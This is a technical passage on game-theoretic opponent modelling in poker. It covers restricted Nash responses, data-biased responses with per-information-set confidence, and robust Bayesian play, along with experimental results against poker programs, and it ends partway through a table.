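The curve from the previous section shows how p selects a strategy. Each unit of exploitability bought half a unit of gain up to an exploitability of 1/3, and an eighth of a unit after that. In the modified game, an extra unit of exploitability is worth accepting only if it brings more than (1 − p)/p units of gain. The first stretch of the curve meets this condition when p is above 2/3, and the second when p is above 8/9. The response, as probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, is therefore

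$$\sigma_1^*=\begin{cases}(1/3,\,1/3,\,1/3) & p<2/3,\\ (1/3,\,2/3,\,0) & 2/3<p<8/9,\\ (0,\,1,\,0) & p>8/9.\end{cases}$$

The two thresholds mark how far the free opponent can compensate for the model, which plays too much rock. Up to p = 2/3, the opponent can play less rock when free and bring the overall frequencies back to a third each. At p = 2/3, this requires never playing rock when free and splitting evenly between paper and scissors. Above 2/3, rock always makes up more than a third of the opponent's overall play, and the player profits by replacing scissors with paper. The opponent can still stop the player from using paper every time by making scissors a third of their overall play. At p = 8/9, this requires playing scissors in every free round, and above 8/9 the opponent can no longer play scissors often enough.

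| p | Response (rock, paper, scissors) | Payoff guaranteed in the class | Gain against the model | Exploitability | Bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.042 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.944 |
| 0.95 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 1 | 4.75 |

Between p = 0.75 and p = 0.85, the guarantee more than doubles, although the player's strategy stays the same. The guarantee rises because the class of opponents it covers shrinks and no longer includes those who limited it. The player's losses to opponents outside the class do not change.

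Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, suggests thinking of p as the player's confidence that the opponent will act like the model. This is a pessimistic way to express confidence, because the calculation treats the remaining probability as perfect counter-play by someone who knows the player's strategy. In this example, a player who is 60 per cent sure of the model plays uniformly and gains nothing.

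The example also shows that p can single out only the corners of the curve, so no value of p picks out the strategy with an exploitability of 0.1. At p = 2/3, every point on the curve with an exploitability from zero to 1/3 is equally good, and the software might return any of them. A player who wants a point in between can choose at random between the strategies at the two neighbouring corners. Playing uniformly with probability 0.7 and (1/3, 2/3, 0) with probability 0.3 gives overall probabilities of 0.333, 0.433 and 0.233, which is the ε-safe best response at 0.1.

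Large games usually have many more corners, so their curves look smoother, but steps can still appear. Li and Huang found a step-like curve in a small version of Liar's Dice, a bidding game with hidden dice. The responses' exploitability stayed low up to a p of about 0.7.

### Solving the modified game

The restriction makes an equilibrium only slightly harder to find. In a linear program for a sequential game, it becomes a set of lower bounds that require the opponent to play each sequence of actions with at least p times its probability in the model. Johanson and colleagues used counterfactual regret minimisation instead because it can handle much larger games.

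Johanson describes the program as having three simulated players. The program computes a strategy for the first. The other two share the opponent's seat. One always follows the model, and the other learns from its regrets as usual. The first player adds up its regret against both, weighted by p and 1 − p respectively.

Computing a restricted Nash response for one seat takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary equilibrium computation. The program restricts only one player at a time, so it has to run once for each seat, which takes about three times as long in total. Solving an abstraction with 6.45 billion states took less than a day on a 2.4 GHz processor. Johanson estimated that computing competitive strategies in much finer abstractions would take less than a month.

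### Building the model from recorded hands

Both the restricted and the ordinary response need a complete strategy for the opponent. For an outside program, the only source may be its play. Johanson and colleagues used a method they call frequentist best response:

1. Record the program playing a large number of hands, with all cards visible even when someone folds.
2. Match each of its decisions to an information set in a smaller, abstract version of the game, and count how often it folds, calls and raises there.
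3. Use the observed frequencies as the model's action probabilities, and assume that it calls wherever there are no observations.
4. Compute a best response to this model within the abstract game.

The restricted version uses the same model and replaces only the last step.

The abstraction ranked hands in each betting round by the expected square of their chance of winning at a showdown, then divided them into five equal groups. Squaring raises the rank of a hand that will probably end up either very strong or very weak, since its holder will later know more about whether it is likely to win.

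The choice of training partner greatly affected the quality of the model. Games in which a program played against itself were poor training data. For example, PsOpti4, one of the test programs, considers at most three bets per round, so it leaves an opponent's fourth bet out of its estimate of the pot. Self-play never reveals this mistake because neither side makes a fourth bet. A simple partner that never folded, and called or raised with equal probability, gave better results because it led the modelled program into many different situations.

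The amount of data needed also varied by opponent. Johanson reports that 10,000 games were enough to produce a winning response to the badly flawed A80. The response to S2298, a near-equilibrium program, needed 600,000 games just to break even.

### Results in hold'em

Johanson and colleagues repeated the previous section's tournament, replacing the tailored best responses with restricted responses and setting p so that the exploitability of each was close to 100 mb/h. They modelled seven programs: the flawed A60 and A80; PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, which together formed the winning entry in the 2006 computer poker competition; and the near-equilibrium programs S1239, S1399 and S2298. The eighth opponent, CFR5, was a near-equilibrium program that used the same abstraction as the responses.

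All figures in this table are winnings in mb/h. Of the last two columns, one gives the average without the match against the modelled program, and the other gives CFR5's result for comparison.

| Modelled program | Best response against it | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average over all eight | Restricted response, average over the other seven | CFR5 against it |
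|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 37 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 32 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 11 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 52 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 50 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 57 | 17 |

Every restricted response beat the program it was designed for by more than CFR5 did. Limiting the risk barely reduced winnings against the three near-equilibrium programs but cut them by about three quarters against A60 and A80. The restricted response to S1239 won slightly more than the best response. This is possible because both strategies responded to an estimated model in a simplified game, so neither was a true best response to the program.

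The improvement against other opponents was much larger. Ordinary best responses lost 42 of 49 matches against programs they were not designed for, sometimes by hundreds of mb/h. The restricted responses lost 12 of the same 49 matches, seven of them to CFR5, and the worst loss was 45 mb/h. Small differences between similar programs also mattered less. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 mb/h against S1239, only 6 mb/h less than the response designed for S1239.

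Four of the restricted responses averaged more than CFR5's 56 mb/h across all eight opponents, but only the response to A60 was clearly ahead. The other three led by 1 to 3 mb/h, which is too little to be meaningful because the results against PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 were accurate only to about 20 mb/h.

The A60 response's lead also depended entirely on A60 being among the opponents. Against the other seven, it averaged 7 mb/h, compared with 51 for CFR5. Preparing for A60 raised the payoff by 489 mb/h against A60 and lowered it by an average of 44 against the others. At those rates, the A60 response wins more than CFR5 on average if the opponent is A60 more than about 8 per cent of the time. Preparing for S1239 made much less difference. That response won 41 mb/h more than CFR5 against S1239 and only about 2 less on average against the other seven.

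All seven restricted responses had roughly the same exploitability, so exploitability did not predict how well each would do against an ordinary opponent outside the class. More of the field probably shared the weaknesses of the near-equilibrium programs than shared those of A60. None of the eight programs adapted to the responses or tried to counter them, so the matches did not test the worst case.

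### Exploitability in the full game

The limit of 100 mb/h applied only inside the abstract game, and in 2007 no one could compute how exploitable the responses were in the full game.

In *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, Bard (2016) made the first such measurements for these responses in the full game of limit hold'em. The modelled opponent was an equilibrium strategy for a distorted game that paid it 25 per cent extra whenever it won a pot. Bard computed restricted responses to this strategy for 13 values of p and varied the level of detail separately for each player in the modified game.

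Giving the simulated opponent a finer view of the cards made the responses less exploitable for nearly any given gain. The free opponent could find more of the player's weaknesses during the computation, so the final strategy had fewer of them. Giving the player a finer view raised the gain but made the response more exploitable in the full game.

Some responses with a positive p were less exploitable in the full game than the equilibrium strategy from the same abstraction. This is impossible within the abstract game, where no strategy is less exploitable than an equilibrium. Bard did not know the cause and warned that the result might be specific to this opponent. A player who sets p by measuring exploitability in an abstraction is estimating the real risk, and may overestimate or underestimate it.

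### The shape of the trade-off

In hold'em, giving up a small part of a best response's gain removes most of its exploitability. Johanson and colleagues plotted gain against exploitability for many values of p, using the models of PsOpti4 and A80. The best responses were exploitable for several thousand mb/h. Johanson points out that lowering p from 1 to 0.99 against PsOpti4, or to 0.95 against A80, removed a large part of this exploitability for a small loss of gain. At every level of exploitability between those of the best response and an equilibrium strategy, the restricted responses also gained more than randomly choosing between those two strategies.

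Li and Huang plotted the same kind of curve for Leduc hold'em, where a computer can calculate both quantities exactly. Their version applies p at each information set instead of once per hand. Against an opponent who called far too often, a response with p = 0.5 achieved 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability. For p up to 0.3, exploitability stayed below 0.06 chips per hand against every opponent in their plots.

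The curves varied a great deal between opponents. Against one opponent who deviated only mildly from equilibrium, the player gained almost nothing without accepting an exploitability above 0.15 chips per hand. The full best response to the opponent who deviated least was the most exploitable strategy in the comparison, at 3.01 chips per hand. Many actions are almost equally good against a near-equilibrium model, and a best response always takes the best one, however small its advantage, so it becomes highly predictable and gains very little.

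Li and Huang compared a restricted response at p = 0.5 with playing the best response half the time, in a test with 24 opponents and models estimated during play. The restricted response gained an average of 0.193 chips per hand, and its exploitability never went above 0.143. Playing the best response half the time gained a little more, 0.227 chips per hand, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

Part of the gain is available at almost no risk. Milec and colleagues used a linear program to find the equilibrium strategy that earns the most against each of their Leduc models, which gives the highest gain possible with zero exploitability. Restricted responses could more than double that gain with exploitability still close to zero.

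### Switching between counter-strategies

A player with several prepared responses must still choose which to use against an unfamiliar opponent. Johanson and colleagues used UCB1 to make this choice, an algorithm for selecting among options with uncertain rewards. UCB1 tracks the average result of each option, adds a bonus for those it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total.

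One team consisted of four ordinary best responses and another of four restricted responses. Both teams were built using models of PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298. Each team played 1,000-hand matches against those four programs and against Bluffbot and Monash, which other developers had written independently and which had finished second and third in an event at the 2006 competition. Every match was played twice with the cards reversed, to reduce the effect of luck.

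Against the four modelled programs, the team of best responses had the highest average, but only because it won so much from A80. It did worse than CFR5 against the other three. Even when the team included the right response, UCB1 had to play some hands with the wrong ones, which lost heavily. The restricted team lost much less when UCB1 tried a wrong response. It won less from A80, but it roughly matched CFR5 against the rest and did not lose to any opponent.

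The order changed against the two unseen programs: the restricted team won more than CFR5 from both, while the team of best responses won the least. Johanson suggests that restricted responses target more general weaknesses, which unrelated programs are more likely to share. The construction gives a reason to expect this, because a restricted response has to give up a small gain against the model if pursuing it would lose too much against a free opponent.

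However, the experiment included only two opposing programs, both fairly weak. In a separate test, another near-equilibrium program beat Bluffbot by 170 mb/h and Monash by 746 mb/h, the latter almost as much as it would win from a player who folded every hand. The experiment shows that restricted responses can work against unfamiliar opponents who make large mistakes, but it provides little evidence about stronger opponents or ones who change their play to counter the team.

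### A faster version based on sampling

The original method needs many passes through a large game tree. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) reduces the work with Monte Carlo restricted Nash response, which follows one randomly chosen line of play on each iteration.

The algorithm first draws the hidden chance event. If the opponent is restricted, their action probabilities come from the model, and otherwise from their accumulated regrets. The player's probabilities always come from regrets. To keep exploring unlikely lines, the algorithm also chooses some actions uniformly at random. When the hand ends, it updates only the information sets along that line and corrects for how likely it was to sample them. Over many rounds, the average strategy approaches a restricted Nash response.

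Ponsen and colleagues tested this on four smaller games: a one-card poker game with a 500-card deck, Goofspiel, a dice-bidding game and a pursuit game in the dark. Sampling produced good strategies sooner than the original method, especially early in the computation, so it is more suitable for computing responses during a match. For p between 0.5 and 0.8, the responses gained noticeably more than equilibrium play for a small increase in exploitability. In every game except the dice game, the trade-off changed most sharply when p was above 0.97.

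For hold'em, they deliberately worked with little data. They observed only about 20,000 games against each of two programs, Poki and Sparbot. Simple counts would have left most situations without any observations. They instead trained a decision tree, which predicts the opponent's action from a few features such as the seat, the number of raises so far and the strength of the opponent's hand if it was visible. They set p to 0.75 and compared the results with equilibrium strategies computed by sampling. The figures are in mb/h, with an estimated standard deviation of 60:

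| Opponent | Equilibrium, 10 hand groups | Restricted, 10 hand groups | Equilibrium, 100 hand groups | Restricted, 100 hand groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poki | 59 | 369 | 191 | 482 |
| Sparbot | −91 | −39 | 46 | 61 |

The restricted strategies won about 300 mb/h more from Poki, a rule-based program designed for games with several players. With 10 groups, this gain was much larger than what an equilibrium player gained by using 100 groups instead of 10. The differences against Sparbot, the commercial version of PsOpti4, were not statistically significant.

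These matches show that a rough model can be enough to profit from a weak opponent, but they did not test how the strategies would do if the model were wrong. Ponsen and colleagues measured exploitability only in the smaller games. Their hold'em program also applied the restriction separately at each information set, and it used p = 0.75 even where the model had few observations. Data-biased responses instead adjust p to the amount of data.

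## Data-biased responses, which set confidence at each decision point

A restricted Nash response applies one probability, p, to the whole opponent model. But a model built by counting actions in recorded hands is much more reliable at some decision points than at others. Every hold'em hand includes an opening decision, while most late situations come up rarely or never. Johanson and Bowling therefore gave each information set its own probability, based on how often they had seen the opponent act there.

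### How sparse data spoil a restricted response

Their test opponent was a program similar to Orange, an aggressive near-equilibrium player that had competed against human professionals in 2007. They built it by solving a version of limit hold'em in which the winner of a pot receives 7 per cent more than usual and the loser's loss is unchanged. In the ordinary abstract game, a best response wins 28 mb/h from this program, which is the most that any strategy in the same abstraction can win.

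Johanson and Bowling recorded up to a million games, with all cards visible, between Orange and Probe, the never-folding training partner from the previous section. They then computed restricted Nash responses for nine values of p and measured each against both the model and the real Orange.

As p rose, the responses won more from the model but began to do markedly worse against Orange itself. They were overfitting, exploiting chance patterns in the sample that were not part of Orange's strategy.

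By a rough count, even a million games provide less than one observation per information set in the last betting round, on average. The abstraction sorts the cards into 625 groups by that round, and figures in Johanson's 2016 doctoral thesis imply that 5,670 betting sequences lead to a decision there, which makes about 3.5 million information sets. Orange can act at most three times in that round per game, so a million games provide at most three million observations. Where the model has only one observation, it predicts that Orange will always take the observed action. Even with ten observations, if Orange really raises half the time, the observed frequency will typically be off by about 16 percentage points.

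With fewer than about 100,000 games, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable. The player would have done better to ignore the data and play an equilibrium strategy.

The source of the data also mattered. Self-play had already produced poor models in the earlier hold'em tests, and Johanson and Bowling found that a million games of Orange playing itself were useless for restricted Nash responses. A response designed to exploit Orange plays differently from Orange, so it reaches situations that never came up in self-play.

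### The default action

Johanson and Bowling kept the earlier rule that the modelled opponent calls wherever there are no observations, because the alternatives had performed far worse. The restricted response gives this guess the same weight as a well-supported observation, and with less data, more of the model consists of guesses.

Suppose the player holds a hand that beats 60 per cent of the opponent's hands, and can either check and go straight to a showdown or bet one more chip. If the opponent always calls, as the model predicts, the bet earns an extra 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 chips on average. If the opponent actually folds every losing hand and calls with every winning one, the bet earns nothing from the folds and costs a chip 40 per cent of the time, so it loses 0.4 chips on average. A player who responds to the model will make this bet, and may also steer earlier play towards such situations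 because they look profitable.

### A separate probability for each information set

The remedy again involves solving a modified game. At information set I, the opponent must follow the model σ̂₂ with probability P_conf(I) and may choose freely otherwise. If σ₂′ is the freely chosen strategy, the opponent's overall probability of taking action a is

$$\sigma_2(I,a)=P_{\mathrm{conf}}(I)\,\hat\sigma_2(I,a)+\big(1-P_{\mathrm{conf}}(I)\big)\,\sigma_2'(I,a).$$

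The other player faces no restrictions, and that player's equilibrium strategy in the modified game is the data-biased response.

The assumed class now has a different width at each decision. Every action must have at least P_conf(I) times its probability in the model, and the opponent can distribute the rest freely. For example, the player might have seen the opponent face a bet four times in one information set, folding once and calling three times. If four observations justify a P_conf of 0.4, the class contains every opponent who folds there at least 10 per cent of the time and calls at least 30 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent can go to any action, including a raise. With a P_conf of 0.9 and the same proportions, the minimums rise to 22.5 and 67.5 per cent.

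With no observations, P_conf is zero, so the opponent is free to take any action at that information set, and the solver assumes the choice that hurts the player most. This removes the need for a default action. In the betting example above, the solver would consider an opponent who folds losing hands and calls with winning ones, so it would no longer predict a profit from the bet.

Software for restricted responses needs few changes to compute data-biased ones. Li and Huang, whose 2026 method for adjusting the restriction during play builds on this construction, changed two lines of a CFR+ program. One line mixes the model into the opponent's actions, and the other measures the opponent's regret against the value of the free part. Strictly, these regrets should be multiplied by 1 − p, because the opponent controls only that share of the decision, but the factor makes no difference since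 the algorithm chooses actions in proportion to their regrets.

The modified game seems to have a linear programming formulation, although Bard writes that it has none. The probability that the opponent plays a sequence ending in action a at I must be at least P_conf(I) · σ̂₂(I, a) times the probability of the sequence leading to I. That constraint is linear, so a linear program can solve small cases. Bard also points out that the opponent's half of the solution is a useful by-product, because it imitates the recorded player while defending against the other player.

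### Choosing the confidence function

Johanson and Bowling tested four ways of turning n, the number of observations at an information set, into a probability. Each has a maximum, P_max, which the designer chooses in much the same way as p:

- The 1-Step function gives P_max after a single observation.
- The 10-Step function gives zero for fewer than ten observations and P_max from ten onwards.
- The 0–10 Linear function rises evenly from zero to P_max over the first ten observations.
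- The 1-Curve function gives P_max · n/(1 + n), which keeps approaching P_max without reaching it.

The table shows the values for P_max = 1. For any other maximum, multiply by P_max.

| Observations | 1-Step | 10-Step | 0–10 Linear | 1-Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.990 |

The 1-Curve function belongs to the family n/(s + n), where s is the number of observations needed to reach half of P_max. A larger s makes the player slower to trust the data. Johanson and Bowling justify this family with a theorem about Bayesian players who are unsure of their prior beliefs, but they offer the other three functions only as reasonable choices.

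### Results against Orange

Johanson and Bowling repeated their tests with data-biased responses, using the same nine settings for P_max as for p. With a million games against Probe, the 1-Step responses overfitted, as the restricted Nash responses had. Because the 1-Step function never uses the default action, bad guesses at unobserved information sets cannot have been the only problem, and frequencies based on a few observations were also causing overfitting.

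The other three functions did not overfit, even at P_max = 1. Unlike a restricted Nash response at p = 1, these data-biased responses were still computed against an opponent free to choose its own actions wherever there was little data. The 1-Curve function gives a weight of 0.5 to a single observation and the 10-Step function gives it none, yet both avoided overfitting. The exact shape of the function may therefore matter less than avoiding full confidence in the first few observations, although a test against one opponent is not enough to establish this.

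To see how much data the method needs, Johanson and Bowling computed 0–10 Linear responses from 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million games. The responses from 100 or 1,000 games won only slightly more from Orange than an equilibrium strategy did, but they were also only slightly more exploitable as long as P_max was below 1. A player with too little data therefore ends up close to equilibrium play, whereas a restricted Nash response would have done worse than equilibrium.

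Data-biased responses also made self-play data usable. Responses built from a million games of Orange against itself still exploited Orange, though they won less than those built from its games against Probe. Data-biased responses performed better than restricted Nash responses even when there was plenty of data from Probe, the conditions that suit restricted Nash responses best.

These results come from play against a single program, Orange, which had a mild weakness and played in the same abstraction as the responses. They show that the method copes with missing data, but not how much it would win from a badly flawed opponent or how exploitable the responses would be in the full game.

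### When plentiful data are misleading

P_conf is based on the number of observations, so if an opponent changes strategy after 10,000 observed decisions, P_conf stays at its maximum for the old behaviour. A P_max below 1 is then the only protection at the information sets with the most data.

Hidden cards cause a similar problem. The Orange tests revealed both players' cards after every game, but in a real match a fold leaves them hidden. A model built only from hands with visible cards would therefore show that the opponent never folds, and the method would set higher confidence in this error as more such hands were added.

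*Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) describes a way to use incomplete records by limiting the strategies that the opponent could be playing, rather than estimating a single strategy. One group of limits concerns how often the opponent's choices lead to each point in the betting, added up over all the cards they might hold, which a player can count without seeing the cards. Another group concerns how often the opponent plays to reach each showdown. Each limit comes from a Wilson score interval, a standard statistical range for an unknown frequency. The assumed class consists of the strategies that fit all the ranges.

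Johanson's 2016 thesis describes a trial of data-biased responses against people on a play-money poker site. The University of Alberta group had records of a million games that visitors had played there against Polaris, its competition program. The group treated these visitors as one opponent and computed a data-biased response to their combined play. The response won an average of 341 ± 59 mb/h over 35,839 games. The 2008 version of Polaris, available on the site at the same time, won 120 ± 14 mb/h over 531,598 games, even though it used a much finer card abstraction.

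The result suggests that casual players share enough weaknesses for a program to profit from a single model of all of them. But visitors chose which program to play, and Johanson could not check whether the two programs faced similar people, so some of the difference may come from weaker players choosing the new program.

Johanson also thinks frequency counts use the data poorly, because they treat every information set separately. An opponent who calls too often with one weak hand probably does so with similar hands. Data-biased responses can work with any model that supplies a prediction and a confidence level at each information set, so a learning method that generalises between similar situations could replace the counts.

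### Why the optimality proof does not carry over

The proof that restricted Nash responses are ε-safe best responses depends on drawing the hidden chance event once per hand. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game as two copies of the original joined by a chance event at the start. The player's expected payoff is therefore a weighted average of the payoffs in the two copies. The payoff in one copy depends only on the gain against the model, and the worst-case payoff in the other depends only on exploitability.

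In a data-biased response, a new chance event at each of the opponent's decisions determines whether they follow the model or choose freely. If the opponent acts twice and P_conf is p both times, they follow the model twice with probability p² and choose freely twice with probability (1 − p)². In the remaining hands, they do each once. The payoff in those hands depends on how the two kinds of action combine, and neither the gain against the model nor the exploitability determines it. When choosing freely, the opponent must also allow for the possibility that their next action will follow the model, so their strategy may differ from the one that would hurt the player most if they were free throughout.

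A small invented game shows that the theorem itself can fail. The opponent may stop the game at once, continue and then stop, or continue twice. The player secretly picks one of three plans beforehand, with these payoffs:

| Plan | Opponent stops at once | Opponent stops at the second chance | Opponent never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sit out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

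The game value is 0, because the player can sit out and the opponent can stop at once. The model predicts that the opponent never stops. Plans A and B both have an exploitability of 1, but A gains 3 against the model and B gains 2.

With p = 0.5 for the whole hand, the opponent continues twice in half the hands and does the most harm it can in the other half. Plan A guarantees 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and plan B guarantees 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the restricted Nash response is plan A.

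With P_conf = 0.5 at each decision, the opponent has two separate chances to stop. They can stop at the first in half the hands and at the second in another quarter, which leaves a quarter in which they never stop. Plan A's guarantee falls to −0.5 − 0.25 + 0.75 = 0, while plan B still guarantees 0.5. No mixture of the plans does better, so the data-biased response is plan B. Plan B gains less than plan A against the model and is just as exploitable, so it is not an ε-safe best response.

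The example also shows why P_max and p are not interchangeable. If the opponent makes four decisions in a hand and P_conf is 0.9 at each, the restriction forces them to follow the model at all four in only about 66 per cent of hands.

This is consistent with the results against Orange. The theorem compares strategies by their gain against the model, and the restricted Nash responses did badly because the model was wrong. A data-biased response has the highest guaranteed payoff against its own assumed class, but its designer has to measure exploitability separately because P_max does not set it. When Li and Huang applied the same probability at every information set in Leduc hold'em, the highest exploitability they measured was 0.062 chips per hand at 0.3, 0.143 at 0.5 and 0.248 at 0.7. The average gain rose from 0.122 to 0.155 and then 0.235. A player with a loss limit of 0.15 chips per hand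 could have used the middle setting, but would have had to measure exploitability to learn that 0.7 was too high.

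## Robust Bayesian play with sets of priors and doubtful beliefs

The confidence function n/(s + n) comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian player starts with a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies and revises it after each observation. If the starting distribution is wrong, the player can lose as much as with any other wrong model. A more cautious player can prepare for a set of starting distributions, or for every strategy that fits the observations well enough.

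### Ordinary Bayesian play

The starting distribution f is called the prior. After the player observes some play Z, Bayes' rule gives a revised distribution, the posterior:

$$f(\sigma_2\mid Z)\;\propto\;P(Z\mid\sigma_2)\,f(\sigma_2).$$

Southey and colleagues worked out the probability P(Z | σ₂) for poker. If a hand ends in a showdown, the player sees the opponent's cards and multiplies the probabilities that σ₂ gives to each action the opponent took. If someone folds, the player does this calculation for every hand the opponent could have held and adds the results. The player can ignore the deal and their own actions because these affect the probability equally for every candidate strategy.

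The Bayesian best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff over the whole posterior. Finding it looks difficult, since the posterior is a distribution over strategies that are themselves distributions over actions. But *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* proves that the player only needs the posterior's average strategy, σ̄₂. If b stands for the opponent's pure strategies, then

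$$\int f(\sigma_2\mid Z)\sum_b\sigma_2(b)\,u_1(\sigma_1,b)\,d\sigma_2=\sum_b u_1(\sigma_1,b)\int f(\sigma_2\mid Z)\,\sigma_2(b)\,d\sigma_2=u_1(\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2).$$

A best response to the posterior is therefore a best response to σ̄₂. In sequential games, the player has to average whole plans of play. Ganzfried (*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, 2025) warns that averaging the action probabilities separately at each information set can change the expected payoffs.

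This result also means that a Bayesian best response does not depend on how uncertain the player is about the opponent's strategy. One player might be sure that the opponent mixes rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Another might believe that the opponent always plays the same action, and assign probability 1/2 to that action being rock and 1/4 to each of the others. Both beliefs imply the same average strategy, so both players play paper in the next round.

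The most common prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which works like a set of imaginary observations. It has a positive parameter αₐ for each action a, and the sum of the parameters is its strength. If the player then sees action a nₐ times in n observations, the average strategy gives it the probability

$$\frac{\alpha_a+n_a}{\sum_{a'}\alpha_{a'}+n}.$$

If the prior in Rock-Paper-Scissors consists of two imaginary throws of each action, a single observed rock changes the opponent's average strategy to 3/7 rock, 2/7 paper and 2/7 scissors. The best response to that average is already pure paper, which has an exploitability of 1.

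### What happens when the prior is wrong

Southey and colleagues tested Bayesian play in Leduc hold'em, using a Dirichlet prior with parameters of 2 for folding, calling and raising at every information set. Before each 200-hand match, the program drew 1,000 strategies from the prior, then updated only their probabilities during play. The researchers compared the Bayesian best response with two simpler methods, one that responded to the most probable strategy in the sample and one that responded to a strategy drawn from the posterior.

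All three did well against opponents drawn from the same prior, and beat Vexbot, an earlier program that modelled opponents from observed frequencies alone. Southey and colleagues note that facing opponents drawn from its own prior is the best possible case for a Bayesian player. Against an exact equilibrium strategy, which no one can beat on average, the three did only slightly better than Vexbot. Within 20 hands, the posterior had settled almost entirely on one of the 1,000 strategies, even though the opponent wasn't playing it.

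The Bayesian program for Texas hold'em used an expert's prior with ten parameters, such as how often a player bluffs. It performed about as well as Vexbot over 200 hands, even against opponents drawn from that prior.

A strong prior can also cause many losses in a simple game. Suppose a player starts with imaginary observations of the opponent playing rock 500 times, paper 250 times and scissors 250 times, but the opponent always plays scissors. The player keeps choosing paper and loses the first 125 rounds before the evidence outweighs the prior. If the prior had given zero probability to the opponent's real strategy and everything near it, no amount of evidence could have corrected it.

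Small errors in the opponent model are less serious. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* shows that if each of the opponent's N action probabilities is off by less than δ, and no payoff is larger than M, the expected payoff changes by less than MNδ. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if each probability is off by less than 0.05, the expected payoff therefore changes by less than 0.15. This bound helps only if the player has some other reason to think the model is nearly right.

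Doing without a prior also creates problems. Southey and colleagues found that Vexbot's opponent model could predict that the opponent always had a winning hand. Vexbot then folded so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected the error.

### Preparing for the worst prior

Johanson and Bowling consider a player who cannot settle on one prior but can name a set F of reasonable ones. The player chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff under the least favourable prior in the set:

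$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{f\in F}\;u_1(\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2^{\,f}),$$

where σ̄₂ᶠ is the average strategy after updating the prior f. Each prior contributes one average strategy, and together these strategies make up the assumed class.

The solution is the ordinary Bayesian best response if F contains a single prior, and an equilibrium strategy if F contains every prior. The second result holds because F then includes priors that are certain, or almost certain, of one particular strategy, and the data barely change them. The assumed class therefore still includes the most harmful opponent, however much the player has observed.

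Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) apply a similar idea to unfamiliar teammates in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They train an agent against the worst probability distribution over a finite set of partners. The resulting guarantee holds for every distribution over that set, but not for partners outside it.

### The Dirichlet theorem

Between these extremes, Johanson and Bowling consider all priors that consist of an independent Dirichlet distribution at each information set, with a strength of at most s. They prove that the best strategy for this set is the data-biased response with

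$$P_{\mathrm{conf}}(I)=\frac{n}{s+n},$$

where n is the number of observations at information set I. The proof shows that the set of priors and the data-biased response have the same assumed class.

Take one information set and a prior of strength exactly s. Write the prior's own average strategy as τ(a) = αₐ/s, and the observed frequencies as σ̂₂(a) = nₐ/n. The posterior average is then

$$\frac{n_a+\alpha_a}{n+s}=\frac{n}{n+s}\,\hat\sigma_2(a)+\frac{s}{n+s}\,\tau(a).$$

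This is the formula for an opponent who follows the model with probability P_conf and otherwise plays τ. Conversely, any freely chosen strategy τ corresponds to a prior with parameters αₐ = sτ(a). (Dirichlet parameters must be positive, so if τ never plays some action, a prior can only come arbitrarily close to it, which does not affect the worst-case payoff.)

A weaker prior, with strength S below s, gives the data more weight. Its posterior average is

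$$\frac{n}{n+s}\,\hat\sigma_2(a)+\left(\frac{n}{n+S}-\frac{n}{n+s}\right)\hat\sigma_2(a)+\frac{S}{n+S}\,\tau(a).$$

The last two terms have a combined weight of s/(n + s), so they amount to another permitted choice for the free part of the opponent's strategy. Including weaker priors therefore does not enlarge the class.

The same argument applies to the whole game because the priors at different information sets are independent, and a player who remembers everything visits each information set at most once per hand. The expected probability of a sequence of actions is therefore the product of the expected probabilities of its steps, so averaging separately at each information set is correct in this case. The two problems have the same assumed class, so they have the same solution.

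The proof requires the player to know which information set each observed action came from, so it does not cover folded hands with hidden cards. It also assumes that the maximum confidence, P_max, is 1. With a lower P_max, the formula corresponds to a strength limit of

$$\frac{s}{P_{\max}}+n\,\frac{1-P_{\max}}{P_{\max}}.$$

This limit grows with the amount of data unless P_max is 1, in which case it stays at s and matters less as observations accumulate. For example, with s = 1, P_max = 0.9 and 900 observations, the player prepares for priors worth about 101 imaginary observations.

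### What the example shows about choosing s

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent has only one information set, so the data-biased response is the restricted Nash response with p = n/(s + n), where n is the number of observations. With the usual model (rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4), the player leaves uniform play once n exceeds 2s (p > 2/3) and switches to pure paper once n exceeds 8s (p > 8/9).

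The table assumes that the observed frequencies match the model exactly. "Middle" is the strategy that plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3.

| Observed rock, paper, scissors | Response with s = 1 | Guaranteed payoff | Response with s = 10 | Guaranteed payoff |
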